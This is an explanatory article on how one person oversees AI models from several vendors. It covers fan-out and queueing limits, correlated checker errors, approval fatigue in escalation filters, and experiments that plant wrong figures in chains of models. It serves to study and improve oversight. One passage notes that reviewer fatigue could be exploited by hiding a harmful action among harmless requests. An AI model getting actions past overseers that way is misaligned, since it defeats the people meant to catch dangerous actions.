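# Human oversight when one person directs AI models from several vendors

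## One person directing several AI models

People who work with AI models often use several from different companies. A programmer may have Anthropic's Claude write code and OpenAI's Codex check it. A student may collect ideas with ChatGPT and then paste the essay into Claude for polishing. In both cases one person divides the work, moves results from one model to another, and decides when the outcome is good enough to use. Human oversight here means that person's checking of the models' work. It is effective if the person finds and corrects the faults before anyone relies on the result, which takes more than being present or clicking "approve".

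The *operator* is the person directing the models, and a *vendor* is a company that develops or supplies a model. Some models only answer questions. Others work as *agents*, which carry out a task in several steps, opening files and running programs, without fresh instructions at each step. An operator can also put one model in charge of others, and this *coordinating model* assigns the work and reports back. The use of several models extends beyond programmers. About 43% of the users described in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) deliberately send different tasks to more than one assistant.

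### A cost report and four models

Suppose an analyst has to use two years of financial filings to report on a company's costs. One vendor's model extracts the figures into a table. Another vendor's model computes totals and growth rates from the table, a third writes the text, and a fourth reviews the draft. The analyst reads the review and signs the report.

Now suppose the company has restated last year's freight costs from $41.2 million to $38.7 million, and the extraction model picks up the old figure. This year's costs are $42.6 million. The computing model correctly calculates growth of 3.4% from the figures it receives, but the right answer is 10.1%. The writing model then describes freight costs as nearly flat. The reviewing model has the draft and the table but not the filings, and it correctly confirms that the text matches the table. Only one model made a mistake, but the report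 is wrong on a point its readers may well act on.

### Chains, panels and parallel sessions

The cost report is produced by a *chain*, in which each model works on the previous model's output. A *handoff* is the point at which one model's output becomes another's input, and for the analyst it mostly involves copying and pasting. Some products automate this step. In the Critique mode of Microsoft's Researcher tool, OpenAI's GPT drafts a research report and Claude then reviews it for structure, completeness and citations. A chain can also return to an earlier model. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who pasted ChatGPT's answer into Google's Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then took the evidence back to ChatGPT to ask whether it was correct.

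In a *panel*, several models answer or judge the same item. The analyst could give the filings to all four models and ask each for the growth in freight costs. If one model uses the old figure and answers 3.4% while the other three answer 10.1%, the analyst has a reason to open the filings. If all four use the old figure, no disagreement alerts the analyst to the error. Microsoft also sells this layout, as Model Council. GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time, and the operator gets a summary of where they agree and diverge, along with both full reports to check it against.

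*Parallel sessions* are separate pieces of work that run at the same time. The analyst might put one model on freight, another on wages and another on energy, with none able to see the others' work. A mistake in one session does not carry over to the others, but one model may use calendar years and another financial years, and only the operator can notice. This layout is familiar to programmers. *ParallelPilot*, a 2026 paper about a tool for supervising such sessions, describes how the difficulty moves from producing code to coordinating and monitoring the agents. For example, one agent may need a part that another has not finished, or two may make conflicting edits to the same thing.

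Engineers use other terms for many of these layouts. In *Building effective agents*, Willison goes through the terms in a 2024 guide from Anthropic. "Prompt chaining" is a chain, and "orchestrator-workers" is a set-up with a coordinating model. "Parallelization" covers both splitting a task into pieces and putting one question to a vote, which is unfortunate because the operator faces a quite different problem in each case. Real projects mix the layouts freely.

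### The operator's four jobs

In all of these layouts, the analyst has to assign each model its piece of the work and specify which filings count, which years to compare and what to do with restated figures. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents. The plans they describe set out goals, constraints and success criteria in enough detail for an agent to act on directly, so planning the work and instructing the agent become a single step.

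The operator also carries context between models, because each model has only its training and the material someone supplies. If the analyst notices the restatement on Monday and mentions it only to the extraction model, the reviewing model won't have that information. Goomanovsky, who runs the software company BAND, aptly calls the person in this position "the router" in his opinion piece *More AI agents can mean more work for humans*. Operators don't paste in everything, so at each handoff they have to choose what the next model needs, often in a hurry.

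The analyst also has to judge the results, and can compare a figure with the filing, compare it with another model's answer, or go by whether the page looks right. These methods take very different amounts of time. One participant in Pyo and colleagues' study would tell ChatGPT what Claude thought and ask for its opinion, hoping to provoke a debate. Such a debate gives the operator more to read, and the operator still has to decide which side is correct.

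Finally, the operator answers for the outcome. The client who receives the cost report deals with the analyst, not with four AI companies. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, uses the term "release work" for what people do to an AI draft before it is safe to send to a client. Answering for a figure includes explaining later where it came from, which depends on the records the operator kept while doing the other jobs. All four jobs need the same person's attention, so time spent moving text between windows leaves less time for reading the filings.

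Long before language models existed, engineers developed the idea of *supervisory control*, in which a person oversees machines instead of operating them, for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. The person sets goals for a computer, watches it and adjusts it occasionally, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare this person to a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the details, and receives summaries back. The supervisor plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes when necessary, and learns from experience to plan better. The process is too complex for the supervisor to follow in full, and most of what the supervisor sees has come through the computer. This scheme fits AI agents well but imperfectly, because an autopilot holds the altitude the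 pilot has set, whereas an agent works out how to do a task and may expand the task along the way. Park and colleagues therefore adapted the scheme for coding agents. They added a stage for waiting, when the developer turns to something else, and separated the review of finished work from monitoring.

### What several vendors add

An analyst with four copies of one vendor's model would have the same jobs. Different vendors make each of them harder.

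Models differ in their strengths and in small conventions. One model may leave a missing figure blank where another writes zero, and a model that later calculates an average will include the zero. Operators learn, or think they learn, these conventions through use. Participants in Pyo and colleagues' study described choosing models based on first impressions, colleagues' recommendations and published test scores, none of which would show how a model records missing figures.

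Each vendor also keeps its own conversation logs and model memories, separate from the other vendors'. If the client asks in June where the 3.4% came from, the analyst has to piece the answer together from four histories, none of which shows what the analyst decided to leave out when copying.

Permission systems differ, so an operator who clicks "allow" in two tools may be granting different powers. VentureBeat's *GitHub's Agent HQ aims to solve enterprises' biggest AI coding problem* contrasts tools that typically get broad access to a whole repository, the store of a project's code, with a system that limits an agent to one branch, a separate line of work within it. In a company, other people make some of these decisions. For example, Microsoft's two modes do not work until an administrator has allowed access to Anthropic's models.

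Terms of service vary on matters such as how long a vendor keeps uploaded documents, whether it may train on them, and what liability it accepts for wrong output. These differences can affect how well one model can check another's work. For example, the analyst may be allowed to give confidential filings to the extraction model but not to the reviewing model, which then lacks the one document that would expose the error.

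Vendors update their models on their own schedules. An analyst may test a whole chain of models in March and find it reliable, then run a different chain in April without having changed anything, because one vendor has released a version that formats negative numbers differently.

Some platforms take over part of the burden. GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets subscribers run Claude, Codex and its own Copilot side by side. In *Pick your agent*, GitHub promises common access rules and audit logs, and says users will no longer have to copy context between tools. GitHub's *Claude and Codex now available for Copilot Business Pro users* (2026) announced the service for more customers under their existing subscriptions, with history shared across devices. These features help with records and permissions but don't address how each model tends to behave.

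### Why people mix vendors anyway

The most obvious reason to use several models is that they differ in capability. One of Pyo and colleagues' participants used Gemini for long documents and Claude for complicated logic. Price also matters. Another participant, who was spending over ten dollars a day, sent trivial questions to a fast, cheap mode and kept the strongest model for work, where fixing mistakes cost more than running the model.

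People also hope that using models from different vendors will give them an independent check. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that UK managers use one AI to check another. This is reasonable, since a second opinion seems worth more when it comes from a different source. How much more depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same things.

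Two checkers are *independent* if learning that one has missed an error does not change the odds that the other has missed it. If each misses one error in ten, two independent checkers both miss the same error one time in a hundred. Their errors are *correlated* if they miss the same items more often than that. For two checkers with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, adding the second checker reduces missed errors from 10 in a hundred to 5.5, while the operator may have expected 1. With *r* at 1, the second checker catches none of the errors the first one missed.

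Errors can be correlated because of the models themselves, which may have learned from much of the same text and have trouble with the same items. The way the work is set up can also correlate them. In the cost report, the reviewing model comes from a different vendor than the extraction model but relies on the same faulty table. Switching to another vendor's model would not help, but giving the reviewing model the filings might. *False consensus* is agreement that does not come from independently checking the evidence. Experiments are needed to determine whether models from different vendors err independently when they do see the evidence.

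The operator also checks the models' answers, but not independently, because the operator has usually seen them first. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. For example, after twenty tables without errors, the analyst stops opening the filings. *Automation bias* means accepting an automated answer over contrary evidence, or missing a fault because the system did not flag it. For example, an analyst has read about a jump in this company's freight bills but lets the 3.4% stand. Researchers typically treated the two separately; *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the work on both and proposes a joint explanation based on attention. Sheridan and Hennessy had already observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may not be how trustworthy it is. They said an operator may intervene too seldom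 in a system that has always done well, and too often in one that has failed before.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use mathematical models to calculate how much one person can supervise, given assumptions about how often agents need attention and how long each check takes. The results follow exactly from these assumptions, which may not hold for any actual analyst. In *Automation*, Sheridan doubted that a single model could cover supervision, any more than one could cover management.

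In experiments on AI models, researchers can plant a known error, such as the old freight figure, and measure how far it spreads. They know the right answer and can repeat the run as often as they like, but the runs usually don't include a person. Audits of logs can show where a disagreement between models disappeared before anyone saw it, but not what the operator was thinking or whether the operator read the message.

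Laboratory studies measure whether a person catches the fault, but they are less realistic. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out four decades ago that an emergency staged often enough to study is no longer rare, and that people may not take a game seriously. Studies in real workplaces avoid these problems, but they are slow, and no two workplaces are alike. In one study they cite, of nuclear plant failures, investigators had only four major events to examine and spent nearly 120 hours per event reconstructing the decisions.

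Interviews and diaries record what people do and why they say they do it. They are weak evidence of whether the checking works, because operators can't report errors that nobody found. Court cases and technical fault-tracing cover only failures that came to light, which are a skewed sample. Trials of new designs can show that a tool helps with a given task, but they often last only an hour or two and are run by the tool's own makers.

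Few studies cover the whole arrangement. Pyo and colleagues come close with a four-day diary study of ten people in their twenties who used several vendors' models, but a diary does not measure error rates. Of the 19 developers whom Park and colleagues observed, two brought a pairing of agents from different vendors. The *ParallelPilot* trial had 16 participants supervise several coding agents at once, which provides evidence about divided attention but little about mixing vendors. Any claim about the analyst's cost report therefore has to combine results from studies of different parts of the arrangement, and those combinations are mostly untested.

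## Mathematical models of how much one person can supervise

If an agent can work alone for twenty minutes, the operator can use that time to supervise one or more others. Roboticists developed formulas for how many agents one person can supervise this way long before people began using several chatbots together. The formulas use only two or three quantities, and the main difficulty is deciding what those quantities are for an AI agent.

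### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it in 2003 from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. *Interaction time* is how much attention it then needs before it can work alone again. (Olsen and Goodrich preferred "interaction effort", because most of it happens in the person's head, where nobody can time it.) The formula is:

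fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

This equals neglect time ÷ interaction time, plus 1. The quotient is the number of other robots the person can attend to during one robot's neglect time, and the 1 is that robot itself.

If an agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out is 24 ÷ 4, or 6. While one agent runs, the operator has just enough time to spend 4 minutes on each of five others before the first needs attention again, which leaves no time for breaks.

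Now suppose that the six agents run in different vendors' tools, and that at each switch the operator needs 2 minutes to recall what the agent was doing and how the tool displays its changes. Interaction time rises to 6 minutes and fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 6 + 1, or 4.3, so the operator can supervise only four of the six agents. The 2 minutes are made up, but Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. They also thought that having different kinds of robots made it worse, because the person has to adjust to each robot's abilities as well as its situation.

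Different kinds of robot also differ in how long they can be left alone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extended fan-out to mixed teams by testing whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. For example, a person might supervise three agents that each work for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of attention, plus one from another vendor that stops for permission every 8 minutes and then needs 3. Ignoring switching time, the first three agents need 12 minutes of attention in total, which is more than the fourth agent's 8, so the team fails the test. With only two of the 20-minute agents, it passes. The person could still manage all four by returning to the fourth agent between visits to the others, but that would require more switching, which this example ignores.

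Crandall and colleagues assume that no robot's performance depends on another's. This assumption suits parallel sessions but not a chain, where an agent may be idle because the previous one hasn't finished, or busy working on a wrong figure it received.

### Time spent waiting

The basic formula gives the operator perfect timing, as if every agent got attention the moment it needed it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting:

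fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of situation awareness. If each agent in the example waits 4 minutes after finishing before the operator looks at it, fan-out drops from 4.3 to 3 (20 ÷ 10 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a military mission. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of that waiting came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% under management by exception, in which the automation goes ahead unless the person objects. That setting should be close to ideal for the operator because it removes most of the queuing,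 but it does not help when the operator fails to notice a problem.

Cummings and Mitchell point out that even this version gives an upper limit, and a sensible operator would stay below it. They cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example with switching, four agents keep the operator busy 92% of the time, and three agents 69%. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated an operator who could run at most ten robots. The human-robot team did best when about half of that capacity stayed free, because the operator could then attend to robots before they ran into trouble. The exact share depends on the simulation's settings.

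### How many robots people managed

Olsen and Wood tested the idea on people in *Fan-out* (2004). Participants raced each other for cash prizes, steering simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured how many were moving on average. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles. For the path-planning robots, it rose to 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles.

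Olsen and Wood's study is often cited for the number eight. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, report that it showed a plateau of about 8 simulated robots, beyond which extra robots brought diminishing returns. They add that Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, and that some tasks seem to have no plateau. But Olsen and Wood only sketched the plateau curve. They explain that finding a real one would take too many trials, so they counted moving robots instead. Their averages run from about 1 to 9 depending on the robot, its speed, the maze and the display, so eight is near the top of a range rather than a constant of human attention.

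Recent work with better displays gives similar numbers. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a three-dimensional map in a headset. The pilots kept track of 5 to 10 drones. With more than that, they mostly reacted to alerts. The sample was small, and the task is not much like checking spreadsheets.

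The formula tends to overestimate fan-out. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes this to neglect time, which combines how long a robot can work alone with how long a person chooses to leave it alone. Olsen and Wood had run into the same problem when they measured neglect time without a person, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it. Their results were too high because real users did not trust the robot and stepped in early. Perkins measured the two parts separately and predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments. For the analyst with the cost report, a vendor's claim that its agent can work for an hour does not determine how often the analyst will check it. An operator who trusts one vendor's agent and not another's will have a different fan-out with each, even if the agents are equally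 good.

### Why a backlog grows so fast

Fan-out treats each agent as needing attention on a regular schedule. Queueing theory deals with work that arrives at random and shows why an operator who seems to be coping can suddenly fall far behind.

Suppose a reviewer can clear 6 items an hour. In the simplest queue, the average time an item spends in the system, including the review itself, is:

average time = 1 ÷ (items cleared per hour − items arriving per hour)

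If a reviewer can check 6 items per hour and 5 arrive per hour, the average time from arrival to completed review is 1 ÷ (6 − 5), or 1 hour. If 5.8 arrive, it is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 hours. A 16% increase in work makes the average time five times as long.

| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
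| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.8 | 97% | 5 hours | 29 |

At 6 arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average. This happens because a reviewer cannot save up idle time. Ten quiet minutes in the morning don't help when three agents finish together in the afternoon, and a reviewer who is busy 97% of the time has almost no chance to catch up.

The calculation assumes that items arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one person does all the reviewing at a steady speed, that nothing leaves the queue unreviewed, and that the queue can grow to any length. The results are long-run averages. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would go home before waits reached 5 hours, but one who leaves items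 for the next day would get closer to that figure over the week. AI agents break the independence assumption, since an operator who starts four of them at nine o'clock may get four results at half past.

Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used the same formulas for a remote pilot making radio calls on behalf of several air taxis. They took the length of the calls, about 14 seconds, from an experiment with real pilots and simulated the timing of the calls. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited about 6 seconds. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and a call waited 56 seconds, almost ten times as long. The wait grew this much even though they assumed that the pilot could switch between calls instantly, which they admit is unrealistic.

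*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for screening AI output in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, includes a proof that capping the reviewer's hours keeps review time within bounds no matter how much output arrives. The cap protects the quality of the review, but unreviewed items still pile up. By Little's law, the average delay equals the backlog divided by the rate at which items get through, so the delay keeps growing as long as the backlog does.

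Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts, misses some errors and has to repair the damage later. They show that AI can reduce the average attention per task and still make tasks wait longer. For example, suppose a job takes 30 minutes by hand. Checking an AI draft takes 10 minutes, but one draft in ten has an error that the check misses and that takes another 2 hours to repair. The average with AI is then 10 + 0.1 × 120, or 22 minutes. But if one job arrives per hour on average, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of 15 minutes by hand and 23 minutes with AI, because the occasional 130-minute job delays the jobs behind it.

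The same example favors AI if a job arrives every 35 minutes instead. The manual queue is then close to overload, and its average wait is 90 minutes, against about 68 with AI. But if one draft in five has a costly error, the average time per job with AI rises to 34 minutes, which is longer than doing the work by hand even before counting any wait. For a team that is already overloaded, Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI helps only if review plus expected rework takes less attention than the manual job, and if enough of the work goes through AI. These conditions don't depend on how fast the AI produces a draft.

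When many drafts are waiting, a rational reviewer in the model also lets more of them through unchecked and spends less time on the rest, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. This happens even if the reviewer is neither tired nor careless, since checking causes the most delay when the most work is coming in.

### A reviewer who tires

People do get tired, of course, and *approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts it into a formula. A coding agent proposes actions, such as deleting files or deploying a program, and a filter gives each one a risk score. Actions with low scores go ahead. The filter *escalates* the rest, which means that it sends them to a person for approval. The person's reliability, *r*, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action:

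*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and *C* is the number the person can review before tiring. With *C* at 25, the first 25 reviews are perfect. At a load of 45, the person is 20 over capacity, so *r* is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. At a load of 65, *r* reaches its minimum of 0.2, and from then on the person approves four out of five dangerous actions.

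Turan ran this on 125 actions. With *C* at 25, the best policy escalated 64% of them (80 actions) and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Under the formula, roughly the last 60 actions reach the person when *r* is at its lowest if all 125 are escalated, compared with only about the last 15 if 80 are. The filter then approves some dangerous actions on its own, but the person catches enough of the others to more than make up for it.

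The best policy is very different when reviewer fatigue is ignored. Turan calculated it for the filter alone, counting a catastrophic miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and found that the filter should escalate almost everything. A designer who ignored the reviewer's limits would therefore choose a policy that does worse when those limits are taken into account.

The percentages themselves are weak evidence. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people's behavior, although experiments have measured how people lapse when they check automated work. The curve starts from a perfect reviewer, which makes the results too optimistic, and it has no term for rest, so breaks have no effect. One author labeled all 125 actions and deliberately chose mostly hard ones. "Dangerous" covers 83 of them, including 52 that only needed someone's approval, so 42% of dangerous actions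 getting through does not mean that 42% of disasters would. Turan also reports that reviewers agreed only moderately about what was risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but these reviewers were three AI personas with different attitudes to risk, so the score is a poor guide to how far people would agree.

The shape of the result is more interesting than the numbers, but Turan says that it follows from the assumed curve. It also depends on the order of review. If the person could always review the actions with the highest risk scores first, escalating another low-scoring action would only add it to the end of the list, where a tired reviewer might still catch it. Escalating everything would then do at least as well as escalating less. An operator who can collect requests and sort them by risk is therefore better off than one who has to answer each pop-up as it appears,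 although the agents have to wait. Someone who wanted a harmful action approved could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding it with harmless requests.

Turan's approach comes from *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most of that work treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. By Turan's account, a method called FALCON instead uses a fatigue curve based on psychological research, so that each case passed to the expert affects how well they handle the next. Another method, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can take and counts some mistakes as more serious than others. Turan combined the two ideas and applied them to the approval of agents' actions.

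If an operator uses tools from several vendors, the load in the formula would presumably be the total across all the tools. Each tool's filter counts only that tool's requests. If three tools each escalate 20 actions, each would seem to be within a capacity of 25, but the operator reviews 60 in total and *r* falls to 0.3.

### Better tools and more autonomous agents

These limits may be temporary, because agents keep improving and can work alone for longer, and better interfaces make them quicker to check. The robot studies support this. In Olsen and Wood's maze, smarter robots more than tripled fan-out, and a smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised the effort per interaction by 25% to 46%.

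Under these formulas, fan-out rises as agents work longer without attention, but only up to a point. With switching included, the 20-minute agent needed 6 minutes of attention and gave a fan-out of 4.3. If it could run for 40 minutes and still need only 6 minutes of attention, fan-out would be 7.7. Keeping the 20-minute run and cutting the attention to 3 minutes would have the same effect. But an agent that works twice as long usually produces more to check. If the review grows from 4 minutes to 8, and switching still takes 2, fan-out is 40 ÷ 10 + 1, or 5. The increase from 4.3 to 5 comes entirely from switching less often. As long as every 5 minutes of an agent's work needs 1 minute of review, fan-out cannot go above 6, no matter how long the agent runs. More autonomy can even leave the operator worse off. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that could work alone for a long time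 but needed instructions in formal logic, which took too long to write.

In the queue, a small increase in the reviewer's speed greatly reduces delays when the reviewer is near the limit. If 5.8 items arrive per hour, a tool that lets the reviewer clear 7 items an hour instead of 6 cuts the average time from 5 hours to 50 minutes. But if the operator uses the free time to start more agents and arrivals rise to 6.8 per hour, the average returns to 5 hours. In Turan's model, doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through from 42% to 22% under the best policy. Escalating everything is still worse, at 39%. Replacing the filter, Anthropic's Haiku model, with the stronger Sonnet model helped less, and the improvement was within the uncertainty about the labels.

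Group commands change the numbers far more. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports a field exercise in which one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles by giving orders to groups of them. Becker and colleagues had people steer up to 500 simulated robots that all received the same command, and found that about 130 worked best for pushing an object through a maze. A coordinating model similarly lets an operator set many agents to work with one instruction. Perkins found that the larger the group, the less the operator can observe or direct any one member. That may be acceptable for a swarm in which any robot can replace another, but it is harder to accept for a cost report, where a single wrong figure from one agent can spoil the whole report.

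Giving orders is also only part of the operator's work, and the robot studies could mostly ignore the rest. A robot in Olsen and Wood's maze stopped moving when it was stuck, so anyone could see that its neglect time had ended. Olsen and Goodrich warned that the end is not always visible, because a robot can head briskly towards its target and into a dead end. The extraction model in the cost report can fail in much the same way. If it copies the old freight figure in its third minute but finishes on schedule in its twentieth, the analyst would put its neglect time at 20 minutes, although its work stopped being acceptable after 3. With 3 minutes of neglect time and 6 for attention and switching, the formula gives a fan-out of 1.5, so the analyst should have been running one agent rather than the four that seemed manageable.

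## Experiments that plant errors in chains of models

Several groups of researchers have planted errors like the old freight figure in teams of models and followed them to the final output.

### From a figure to a conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball* (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact), Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain much like the analyst's. A Researcher agent extracts figures from companies' filings with the US financial regulator. An Analyst uses them to compute growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the draft for consistency. Each agent receives only the text from the agent before it, so only the Researcher reads the filings.

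Singh and Pawar put 140 questions about real filings through this chain. They planted 346 wrong figures, two or three per question, right after the Researcher finished. Most were dollar amounts raised or lowered by 15% to 40%.

One example uses Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Analyst receives $71.2 billion and computes an 8.3% increase. The Writer reports that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, which aren't in the figures. The Reviewer finds the text internally consistent and approves it as a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

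After each stage, Singh and Pawar looked for the planted errors in two ways. OpenAI's gpt-4o flagged suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Errors the judge found | Errors the program found | Errors either found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
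| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The freight figure shows why errors get harder to find. In the extraction table, anyone can compare $41.2 million with the filing. Once the table becomes "growth of 3.4% to $42.6 million", a checker has to divide 42.6 by 1.034 to get back to 41.2. "Freight costs were nearly flat" fits many figures, so a checker can't recover the original from it.

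Part of the decline may be less worrying, because the Writer presumably left out many numbers, and a judge can't flag a figure that is no longer there. In a later run without any checks, the wrong figures were still present in 92.2% of cases after the Analyst but in only 65.9% after the Writer. The 23.7% of errors that neither method found in the final report may include some that the report no longer contained.

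Singh and Pawar also tried other models as judges of the Researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to see. The weakest, Meta's Llama 3, found 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, found 87.0%. All of them did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a wrong percentage often looked absurd, while a wrong dollar amount could plausibly be true. Newer models may score higher, but without the filing no model can tell which of two plausible amounts the company reported. The old freight figure is 6.5% above the restated one, a smaller error than any of those in the dollar amounts in this experiment.

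### Checks at each handoff

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar varied where a program checked figures against reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained in the final report. That fell to 58.4% with one check at the end and to 16.2% with a check at every handoff. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% with no check to 68.6% with handoff checks.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their checks differed in more than timing. The handoff checks passed corrections on to the next agent, while the end check could flag a wrong figure only when no agent was left to correct it. An analyst warned at the end can still open the filing and fix the report, so the 58.4% is weak evidence of how well a person's final check would work. The handoff checks also had the right figures to compare against,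 whereas an analyst has to find each figure in the filings.

The individual checks were much less effective later in the chain. They flagged 75.4% of the planted figures at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. Singh and Pawar call the remainder the escape rates and multiply them to predict how many errors get past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to formatting, since the program can miss a figure that an agent has rounded or converted to other units. But the multiplication is also valid only if an error that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the next, and their results contradict this. All three checks together flagged 76.9% of the planted figures, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. The later checks mostly flagged figures that the first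 had already flagged, so 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the prediction. Formatting could explain this too, because a figure that the program fails to match at one handoff will probably be hard to match at the next. Survival was below 23.1% presumably because some of the missed figures dropped out of the text without being flagged.

The third escape rate, 89.3%, also overstates how often errors in prose went undetected, because it counts all 346 planted figures. Earlier checks had left only 24.6% of them in the text by that stage, so flagging 10.7% of the total means flagging roughly 43% of those that remained.

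Reports made with handoff checks had a lower average quality score, 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for no check and 4.44 for the end check. In about a third of the cases that the program flagged, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The scoring covered only internal consistency, so a consistent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

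Because Singh and Pawar planted every error at the start of the chain, the first check was bound to look the most valuable. That check would not catch a later error, such as an Analyst dividing by the wrong year. They also ran each chain on a single base model, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to measure detection by stage and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the checks. The results therefore apply to the analyst's chain of tasks but not to its mix of vendors.

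### Chains in which errors shrink

Later models can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models on general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the reference facts didn't support. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Of the claims they followed from one model to the next, the receiving model corrected 35.2%, deleted 11.4%, weakened the error in 19.4%, kept it in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. Some true statements disappeared along with the false ones, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

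These chains mixed vendors, using OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B. The main result can't separate the effect of passing work along from the effect of switching models. The average score in first position equals GPT-5.3's overall average, and the average in third position equals LLaMA's, so apparently GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third. The score may have dropped partly because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims.

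In a separate test of all six possible orders, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it benefited from building on the other models' work, but by less than the headline result suggests. The chains ending with GPT-5.3 were also the most factually accurate, at about 0.79 compared with 0.77 for those ending with LLaMA. An operator would therefore put LLaMA last based on the first measure, but GPT-5.3 last based on factual accuracy.

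The models produced the errors in these results on their own. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs with planted errors but give no separate results for them. No published experiment seems to have followed a known wrong figure through a chain of models from different vendors, which is the analyst's situation.

The two chain experiments probably produced different results because the later models had different information to check claims against. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were ones that models learn about in training. LLaMA can use that training to reject a false claim about photosynthesis. Its training doesn't cover a company's restated freight costs, and Singh and Pawar's Reviewer had no filing in which to look them up.

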